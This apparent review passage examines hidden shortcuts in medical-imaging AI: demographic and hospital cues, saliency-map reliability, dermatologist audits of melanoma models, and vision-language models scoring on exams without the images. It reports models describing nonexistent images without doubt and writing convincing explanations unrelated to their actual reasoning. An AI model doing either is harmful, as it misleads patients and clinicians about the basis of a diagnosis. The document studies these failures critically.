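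This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' findings. Within each comparison, Yang's networks learned from the same patients, with the same link between age and disease. Networks that encode more about age may well use more of it under those conditions, as Brown and colleagues also found with their skewed data. Encoding is a poor guide to how much networks use age when that link differs between their training data. Yang and colleagues also correlated encoding with unfairness without isolating its effect, so some other difference between the training settings could have influenced both.

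The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks that diagnosed well in Boston generally diagnosed well elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and patient trait they examined, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three others, the relationship was positive but weak.

Networks that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. Some of Yang's training methods removed this information, while others improved performance on whichever group had the worst results. Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that the networks with information removed were slightly fairer on new patients. A probe can therefore help developers choose between candidate networks, even though it can't show that any one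 of them uses a patient's race.

### Removing a trait from the features

Researchers can also remove information from a finished model's features without retraining the model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays from Boston, six pretrained networks and 24 patient traits. For each trait, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the features from the trait, then subtracted its predictions from the features. They trained a new classifier on what was left and measured how much its AUC fell, averaged over ten findings.

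| Trait | AUC for predicting the trait | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing sex, the most strongly encoded trait, made almost no difference. Removing heart failure caused the largest fall, though even that was small. Heart failure is also medically relevant, because it can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to build up in and around the lungs. How strongly a trait was associated with a finding in patients' records explained about half of the variation in the falls, and the traits ranked in nearly the same order across all six networks.

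Kim and colleagues also found that removing race did not close the large gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served racial groups, which averaged 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. They suggest that the gap comes mainly from differences between groups in how findings appear and how common they are.

The subtraction removed only information that a linear formula could capture. A more flexible classifier could still predict sex and race from the remaining features, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. A diagnostic model with the same flexibility might use that information. The new classifier trained after the subtraction could also have learned to use other cues in place of the lost one, so a small drop in performance doesn't rule out that the original classifier used the trait.

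### Hospital traces in pathology models

Laboratories prepare, stain and digitise tissue in slightly different ways, and pathology foundation models can identify which hospital a sample came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*.

De Jong and colleagues introduced a measure called the robustness index in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). It measures whether the images a model represents most similarly tend to share a tissue or cancer type or only a hospital. On the original scale, a score above 1 means that biology affects the model's representations more than the hospital does. Only one of the ten models they tested scored above 1, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

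Kömen, de Jong and colleagues then built a larger benchmark, PathoROB, described in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), it covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 and that none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Standardising stain colours and correcting features for differences between centres did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres. Some developers now publish PathoROB scores for new models alongside accuracy, according to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin.

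These scores measure what the features encode, but de Jong and colleagues also found evidence that the hospital affects diagnoses. When classifiers built on the features got a cancer type wrong, the errors were attributable to images of other cancer types from the same hospital. This effect probably depends on the classifier. One that labels a sample by its most similar images will be affected by everything that makes images similar, including the stain, while a trained classifier can learn to give hospital-related features little weight.

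*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) explains that adjusting the colours reduces visible differences in staining but leaves hospital cues deeper in the features. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang used a form of unlearning to remove those cues, as other researchers had tried to do with ink and rulers in skin images. A small add-on network adjusted the pathology models' frozen features. This made the hospital much harder to identify, while disease classification stayed as good as before or improved, so good diagnosis may not require most of the hospital information. As with the chest X-ray features, a different classifier might still find hospital traces that Zhang's missed.

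Developers can also retrain the foundation model. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that PathoROB scores rose by 0.048 to 0.366 for every model tested, with comparatively little change in how well the features separated biological classes. The scores tended to level off at about 0.9, so the retrained models' features still held some information about which hospital an image came from.

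## Explanation maps and expert audits of a model's cues

A probe can show that a network has encoded a patient's sex, but it can't show which part of an X-ray led to a particular diagnosis. Researchers usually look for that part with a saliency map, like the ones that highlighted the side markers in the COVID-19 study.

### Two ways to compute a saliency map

Gradient-based methods measure how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If f is the model's output and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, this is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. According to *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, the earliest maps of this kind display that derivative for every pixel.

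Grad-CAM, a very popular variant, uses the network's internal features instead of the pixels. By its last layers, a network has reduced the image to a coarse grid, with many features at each grid position. One version of Grad-CAM scores each position as

max(0, Σₖ Aₖ · ∂f/∂Aₖ)

where Aₖ is the value of feature k at that position. The software then enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the image, so the result is a set of soft blobs.

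Occlusion-based methods hide part of the image, run the model again and record how much the output changes. Hiding one part at a time can miss cues that duplicate each other. Suppose an X-ray has two side markers, and a model's output is 0.9 if either is visible and 0.3 if neither is. Hiding either marker alone doesn't change the output, so each looks irrelevant. A method called SHAP avoids this by hiding many combinations of regions and averaging each region's effect across them. Here, a marker adds 0.6 when the other is hidden and nothing when the other is visible, so each marker scores 0.3.

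Both kinds of map show which parts of an image mattered to the model's output, but not which property of those parts the model used. A bright patch over a mole could mean the model responds to the pigment network, the mole's darkness or its size. A map centred on the optic disc would have looked correct even if the glaucoma networks were only measuring the disc's size.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with a melanoma model in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They tried three methods, including Grad-CAM and a form of SHAP that tested 100,000 combinations of hidden regions and took about an hour per image. They could conclude only that the model might be focusing on the lesion, and even that depended on the method.

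### Maps and radiologists' outlines

One way to check saliency maps is to see whether they highlight the disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) asked two radiologists to outline ten kinds of finding on Stanford X-rays. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree. The researchers then made maps with seven methods and turned each map into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold.

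The outlines were scored on overlap and hit rate. Overlap was the area two outlines shared, divided by the total area they covered together. The hit rate was the share of images in which the map's highest point fell inside the radiologists' outline. Findings the model had missed did not count against the maps.

Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was about a quarter lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower. The gap was generally larger for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For consolidation and partial lung collapse, however, Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the second group's.

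The most striking result was for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, which the model detected with an AUC of 0.969 even though the highest point on the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM may be too coarse to pick out a thin tube, or the model may have recognised these patients by some other cue, in which case an accurate map should miss the device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the maps or the models were at fault. Telling the two apart requires models whose cues the researchers already know.

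### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made models that reached answers by non-expert routes by planting cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, and each accompanied one class. For example, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The researchers counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if no cue switched more than 10%.

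They compared maps using a similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The ideal map for a flawed network would highlight only the planted cue. On tagged hand X-rays, the flawed network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against this ideal, depending on the method. But maps from the sound network, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

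Someone who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On those images, three of the four methods gave maps that were only weakly similar between the flawed and sound networks (0.35 to 0.39), but a user normally has just one model and can't make that comparison. Consistent with this, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concluded that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's reliance on a planted cue, but in forms that people often can't perceive.

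Adebayo and colleagues also tested this on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation provided | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
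|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Concept scores measure how much a model's output depends on something the user has specified, such as the tag. Only people who had both the scores and the warning tended to reject the flawed model. Saliency maps made people somewhat more doubtful of it, but not enough to reject it. A radiologist might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs, though the task of noticing an unexpected cue is similar.

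In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) got more encouraging results with other methods. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive X-rays. The test images had the same cue in the same proportion, so the AUC rose as the cue became more common, reaching almost 1 when every positive image had it.

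For each map, the researchers measured how much of the planted cue fell within the 10% of pixels with the highest scores. They used only images whose diagnosis changed when they added the cue, so they knew the network was relying on it. SHAP located tags extremely well but bright lines poorly. Attri-Net, a network that produces a map for each disease and diagnoses from that map alone, performed best overall.

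Guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method, scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the cue. This helps explain why Adebayo found it both the best at highlighting a tag that mattered and the most prone to false alarms. The method probably highlights conspicuous objects regardless of how the network uses them.

Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing network, but their scoring depended on knowing exactly where the cue was, and they left tests with people for later work. SHAP maps may well contain evidence of a shortcut, but it is unclear whether an unsuspecting user would notice it.

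Developers still use maps as reassurance. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model published in 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correctly classified images. They judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, and saw signs of artefacts in 9%. A review like this can catch a model that relies on a side marker, but would miss one that relies on image sharpness, because sharpness is also present inside the lungs.

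### Comparing maps from three networks

In December 2025, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* introduced OSCAR, a method that has a computer compare the maps, so that nobody has to recognise the cue by eye. To check whether a model diagnoses disease partly through patients' sex, for example, researchers would:

1. Train two more networks, one to detect the same disease from data in which it is equally common in men and women, and another to predict sex.
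2. Make a saliency map of every test image with each of the three networks, divide the maps into regions and rank the regions by importance.
3. Take each region's median rank across all the images, which gives one overall ranking per network.
4. Subtract whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict from the other two rankings, and correlate what remains.

A high correlation means that the model under test gives weight to the same regions as the sex network, more than both models' similarity to an ordinary disease detector would explain.

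The researchers tried this on Stanford X-rays with an extreme link between sex and effusion. All but 25 of the 5,000 training images with effusion were of women, and all but 25 of the 5,000 without it were of men. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It was 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. The correlation fell towards zero as the researchers made the X-ray training data more balanced.

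A probe would have been less informative. For the first network design, a probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.924 after the most skewed training and 0.909 after balanced training, even though the skewed network did much worse on its worst-served group. For the second design, the probe's AUC fell further, from 0.877 to 0.758.

On the X-rays, the regions responsible were spread widely. The researchers suggest that the networks may partly detect the shadow of breast tissue, but caution that this is a human explanation. They also tried reducing the influence of these regions in the finished models. Accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 25.9% to 30.3% with one design and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% with the other, so locating the shortcut did little to fix it.

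OSCAR can find a cue that people can't see, but only if someone suspects the trait behind it and has recorded that trait for every patient. It also shares the weaknesses of the maps it uses, which came from Grad-CAM in the main experiments. Averaging over many images removes some noise, but two networks can still rely on the same region for different reasons.

### An audit of five melanoma models

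To find out which property of a region matters, DeGrave and colleagues replaced saliency maps with counterfactual images, as some of them had done for COVID-19. This time, they asked dermatologists to describe the changes. The audit later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). It covered five models:

- DeepDerm, a reconstruction of Esteva and colleagues' classifier, trained on the same images as the original.
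- ModelDerm 2018, an academic model. A later version has European approval.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two phone apps available to the public.
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 melanoma-detection competition. The team trained this version themselves.

The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images and 889 ordinary photographs, all of melanomas or harmless lesions that resemble them. They trained a separate image-editing network, called a generator, for each pairing of melanoma model and image collection. Training rewarded the generator for producing an image that looked real, that got a requested score from the melanoma model, and that the generator could turn back into something close to the original. The generator could make a "benign" and a "malignant" version of the same lesion, one on each side of the model's decision threshold.

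An earlier version of this technique could introduce changes that had no effect on the model. DeGrave and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a red dot to every melanoma in a generator's training images, but not to the images used to train the melanoma model. The old technique altered the dot when it made benign and malignant versions, which could have led someone to think the model relied on it. It rewarded edits for resembling real images with a particular score, whereas the researchers rewarded edits for resembling any real image, and their generator did not alter the dot.

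The team selected 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs that had usable pairs for all five models, giving 960 pairs. Two dermatologists, both study authors, viewed the pairs in random order without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. Each dermatologist used their own words for the first 100 pairs. The team then grouped these descriptions into a list of standard terms, to which the dermatologists could still add new ones.

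| Cue | Effect on the models | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards melanoma for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Recognised sign |
| Blue-white haze | Usually towards melanoma, most prominently for SIIM-ISIC | Recognised sign |
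| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Either way, depending on the model | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| More textured surrounding skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | May reflect age, sun exposure or body site |
| Hair | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma on photographs | May reflect body site |
| Pinker image | Either way, depending on the model | Probably lighting or colour balance |
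| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma on photographs | Could be shadow, camera settings or skin tone |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every model and appeared in most pairs. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, as it had trained only on ordinary photographs. In photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which had trained only on images of light skin. All five models therefore used some expert concepts, but they combined them with cues that no dermatologist would be likely to cite.

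The models' mistakes showed the same mixture. Scanoma called one harmless lesion malignant partly because of its dark pigment and atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team would have wanted to biopsy that lesion. It misclassified another partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, a reason that is harder to defend.

The researchers also used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each model agreed with each dermatologist on which image in a pair was more malignant. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less than that. The models and dermatologists generally agreed, but ModelDerm's kappa was negative on dermoscopic images and low on photographs. Of the five models, Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both kinds of image, although other models were more accurate.

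### Dependence on the generator and the dermatologists

The audit can show that a visible property raises or lowers a model's output on realistic images. The researchers confirmed this for one cue without using a generator, by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and running them through the models again. Pinker images got lower melanoma scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, as the audit had found. The researchers could not repeat this check for most other cues because no existing tool could reliably change only the cue, for instance by adding an atypical pigment network.

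The frequency of a difference is a poor guide to its importance. The dermatologists noticed a change in pinkness most often in SIIM-ISIC's pairs (42%), but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose average output fell by 0.17. Frequency also depends on how many lesions a cue applies to, how easily the generator can change it and whether a dermatologist notices it.

The generator's settings affect the results too. DeGrave and colleagues gradually relaxed the penalty for departing from the original image until they could see clear differences. Some of the resulting image pairs differed in several ways at once, and the generator could not separate darker skin tone from poorer lighting. As with RoentMod, the edits might also include changes too subtle to see. Retraining the generator produced similar changes, at least for Scanoma, so the main findings probably don't depend on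 a single training run.

The audit also doesn't measure how much a doubtful cue reduces accuracy. SIIM-ISIC was sensitive to colour, lighting and the darkness of surrounding skin. It had trained only on dermoscopic images, yet it was the most accurate of the five models on ordinary photographs. All five did poorly on a set of 282 Stanford images that none had trained on. That set included more varied skin tones and rarer conditions, and the audit can't show how much of the failure came from any particular cue.

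The list of cues is also limited to differences that the dermatologists could see and describe. Because they used their own words, they reported some cues that a fixed list might have missed, such as the texture of the surrounding skin. But a pattern that only a network responds to, and that dermatology has no name for, could affect the diagnosis more than dark pigment does and still not appear in the results.

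## Vision-language models that answer without the image

DeGrave and colleagues needed two dermatologists to put a melanoma model's cues into words. A vision-language model writes its own explanation, often in a clinician's terms, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. These models also process a question along with the image, so they can use shortcuts that an image classifier can't.

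A vision-language model usually has one network that turns the image into numerical features and another component that converts those features into the format a language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted image with the question and generates its answer a word or part of a word at a time. It has usually been trained on a large amount of text before it receives any images, so it has already learned which diagnoses go with which symptoms and how people write exam questions.

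Some of the text in a question is legitimate evidence. If it mentions a fever and a productive cough, a clinician will think of pneumonia before seeing the X-ray. But an exam question also contains cues that a clinician wouldn't get from a patient, such as the wrong options its writer chose. The question and its answer may even be online. A model that relies on these cues could score well on the exam but do badly in a clinic.

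### Correct answers with flawed explanations

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 with vision, an OpenAI model, 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) Image Challenge, a quiz for medical professionals. They asked the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties and then graded the three parts of the model's responses against the journal's explanations.

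The model answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. Physicians scored 77.8% without reference materials, a difference that could be due to chance, and 95.2% when they could look things up. But the model's explanation was flawed in 35.5% of the questions it answered correctly. Of those correctly answered questions, 27.2% had errors in the image description, 12.4% in the reasoning, and 8.9% in the recalled knowledge. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions shown from different angles had the same cause.

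These rates are approximate. Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis, and a second grader of the internal-medicine cases agreed only moderately with the first about the image descriptions. Some flaws may have gone unnoticed, since specialists who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws. Nobody graded the physicians' own reasoning, so it is unclear how often people who pick the right answer also misdescribe the image.

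Other studies of the same model suggested that much of its accuracy came from the text. In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, the model answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, and adding the images did not improve its accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* describes work by Huppertz and colleagues in which diagnostic accuracy was 8.3% with images alone and 29.1% with clinical context added.

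### Removing and swapping the images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports six stress tests of newer models. The questions came from NEJM and the medical journal JAMA, and each pairs a short case description with one or more images. The table gives accuracy before and after each change to the images. A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored poorly even with the images.

| Model | NEJM, image removed | JAMA, image removed | 175 image-dependent questions, image removed | 40 questions, image swapped |
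|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% | 83.3% → 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% | 80.8% → 47.5% |
| o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% | 76.7% → 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% → 66.5% | 80.5% → 78.4% | 58.9% → 33.7% | 71.7% → 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 46.3% → 3.4% | 36.7% → 41.7% |

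The small losses on JAMA don't necessarily indicate shortcuts. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text, so a doctor might also do well without the images.

Gu and colleagues ran a more revealing test on 175 questions from the NEJM set, chosen because clinicians agreed that the image was essential and the text gave no clues. Four of the models scored between 33.7% and 37.7% without the image, while guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer, which is a sensible response to a missing image.

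Shuffling the answer options on these questions lowered the image-free scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 by 4 to 6 points and left o4-mini's unchanged. This is weak evidence that the models relied on the order of the options, because 6 points is only about ten questions, and shuffling also raised GPT-5's score *with* images by almost 5 points.

Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. Gu and colleagues swapped one to four of them for irrelevant answers from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level of guessing. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as one would expect if the model used the image to rule out the new options.

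The image-free result suggests that the cue was the combination of answer options. Some of these questions amounted to little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so they differed mainly in their options. A model might have recognised a familiar set from its training data, or inferred which answer the others had been chosen to resemble. Either strategy would fail once the original wrong options were gone.

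In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown". This gave the models a way to abstain, but without images most of them scored higher than before. GPT-5 gained about 5 points. A model that was guessing would also gain 5 points by ruling out "Unknown", because its chance of being right would rise from one in five to one in four. The paper describes the gain as consistent across models, but its results show o3 losing about 3 points.

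For the image swap, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, which then counted as correct. Four of the models lost between 24 and 34 points. The researchers interpret this as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers, though they acknowledge that some of the loss may come from the new images being harder to read. But the result is also evidence that the models use images. The text had not changed, so a model that relied only on the text would have kept giving its old answers, and if it had done well before, nearly all of those would now be wrong. GPT-5 instead chose the newly correct option 51.7% of the time.

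Models can stick to a familiar answer outside medicine too. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) changed classic visual illusions so that the usual answer no longer applied. Models often still gave the usual answer, although people could easily see the change.

In the last stress test, the researchers asked the models for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions, which lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. In the explanations, they found correct answers justified by features that were not in the image, as Jin and colleagues had found with the older model.

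### Descriptions of images that don't exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about images that were not attached. The questions covered 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to number plates. The paper defines a mirage as a response that describes a missing image without expressing any doubt. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

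When asked to identify the tissue on a non-existent microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Each cited the structures a pathologist would expect to see in that tissue.

The measured mirage rate depends on the scoring. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and counted any response that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that its own automated judges overestimated the overall mirage rate on a similar task compared with human reviewers. Asadi and colleagues also found fewer mirages in ordinary chat products than in developer interfaces, but the mirages returned when they added a line saying that there was one attachment.

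To test which diseases the models invent, researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. Diseases were more common in its answers than normal findings and refusals combined, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload failed without anyone noticing, a patient could receive an alarming diagnosis that wasn't based on any image.

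### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four of the models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. The models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their original accuracy when the images were missing, and medical benchmarks were among the most affected.

This measure doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy (50 ÷ 70) without using any shortcut.

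The most extreme result came from a small language model that can't process images, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The researchers trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it beat every frontier model in the comparison, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It must have relied on patterns in how the questions and answer options were written. The radiologists had presumably not practised on 100,000 similar questions, so the comparison doesn't show who reads X-rays better.

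The small model also wrote explanations, some of which were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations. They described visual findings, although the model had never received an image. A model can therefore learn to write a convincing explanation in expert concepts without using those concepts to reach its answer. The same could be true of a vision-language model that does receive the image, but not of a model built to diagnose only through such concepts.

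### Telling a model to guess

To find questions that don't need an image, developers often remove the image, tell a model it is missing and ask for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method underestimates how well models can answer without the image. On all three benchmarks they tried, GPT-5.1 scored lower when told the image was missing than when prompted as if it were there. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

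The researchers suggest that when the model behaves as though it can see an image, it picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. That is possible, but they tested only one model this way, and the extra instruction to guess might have lowered its score for other reasons, such as by making its answers more hesitant. Either way, a question that a model gets wrong when told to guess may still be answerable without the image.

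### Filtering out the compromised questions

The researchers propose a stricter filter, called B-Clean. They first run every model in the comparison without images and delete any question that at least one model gets right. They then compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The table shows results for three benchmarks. MicroVQA is about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM covers general medicine.

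| Benchmark and model | All questions, with images | All questions, without images | Remaining questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MicroVQA** (240 of 1,042 remain) | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| **MedXpertQA-MM** (514 of 2,000 remain) | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
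| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **MMMU-Pro** (428 of 1,730 remain) | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro came first every time. The only change in the rankings was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on two of the three benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, their scores had been almost level beforehand.

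The middle column also weakens one of the paper's broader claims that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, the score without images exceeded the gain from adding them. By these figures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

The filter removed about three quarters of the questions, but lucky guesses alone would remove many. Suppose every question had five options and required the image, so three models could only guess without it. If their guesses were independent, the chance that all three got a given question wrong would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, and the filter would delete the other 49%. The share of compromised questions is therefore well below the share deleted.

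The filter also makes the remaining scores look worse. It keeps only questions that every model answered incorrectly without the image, so the wording of those questions may be misleading. Scores of 15% to 23% on MicroVQA, close to the 20% expected from guessing, are still poor for models given the image. But they are not a fair estimate of how well the models interpret microscope images in general, and Asadi and colleagues advise against treating them as absolute measures.

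### What a score without images leaves open

A model's scores with and without images don't show how often it uses the images when it has them. For example, a model might get 60 of 100 questions right without the images and 80 right with them. When it has the images, it could still answer 60 of those 80 from the text and use the images only for the other 20. Or it could use the images for all 80 and rely on the text alone only when the images are missing.

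A high score without images therefore points first to a flaw in the benchmark, because its questions can be answered without seeing the images. Neither this score nor that of a classifier trained on masked images shows how a model answers when it has the full image. Gu and colleagues' swap test is better evidence of that, because it changed the image and kept the question fixed.

### Looking inside the models

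In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model was ignoring an image it had been given. They studied Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, two models whose internal features can be inspected.

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the model used the image, so the researchers ran each question with and without it. They labelled the response with the image mirage-like if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They also reworded each question slightly and looked for pairs of wordings where only one produced a mirage-like response. Within each pair, the image and the meaning of the question were the same.

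They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's internal features. With the paired examples, linear probes on the main features passed between layers were right 57% to 75% of the time, where chance was 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes did better on every benchmark, but sometimes by only one to three percentage points.

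Another kind of probe used the difference between the features with and without the image, and scored 71% to 97% on the paired examples. These scores are less impressive than they sound because the researchers had defined the labels by comparing responses with and without the image.

The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions give little away. To measure how much the wording helps, the researchers calculated

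log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer without an image. A positive value means that the question's wording makes the correct answer more likely. For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model ignores the image and answers from the text. In the other, which they think is more common on VQA-RAD, the question leads the model to form internal features resembling those of an image it hasn't seen, and the model answers from these features. If they are right, cleaning up benchmark wording would help only with the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis, and like other probe evidence, theirs is correlational.

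### Evidence from newer tests and models

The frontier models that Asadi and colleagues tested all date from 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, described in April 2026, scored 93.8% on a test of handling missing context, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the model. The best earlier Claude model scored 80.8%. This suggests progress in noticing missing material in general, but the test was not specific to medical images.

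Newer exam questions reduce the chance that a model has already seen the answers. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training. The highest score across all 839 questions was 94.8%. When the models received the images, their odds of answering an image question correctly were about a third of their odds on other questions. Without the images, the odds fell to about a ninth, so the images seem to have helped.

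Models can perform much better on text than on images. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports that ten models were right on 88.4% of text tasks about low back pain but did poorly in a smaller exploratory test that required them to diagnose from images alone.

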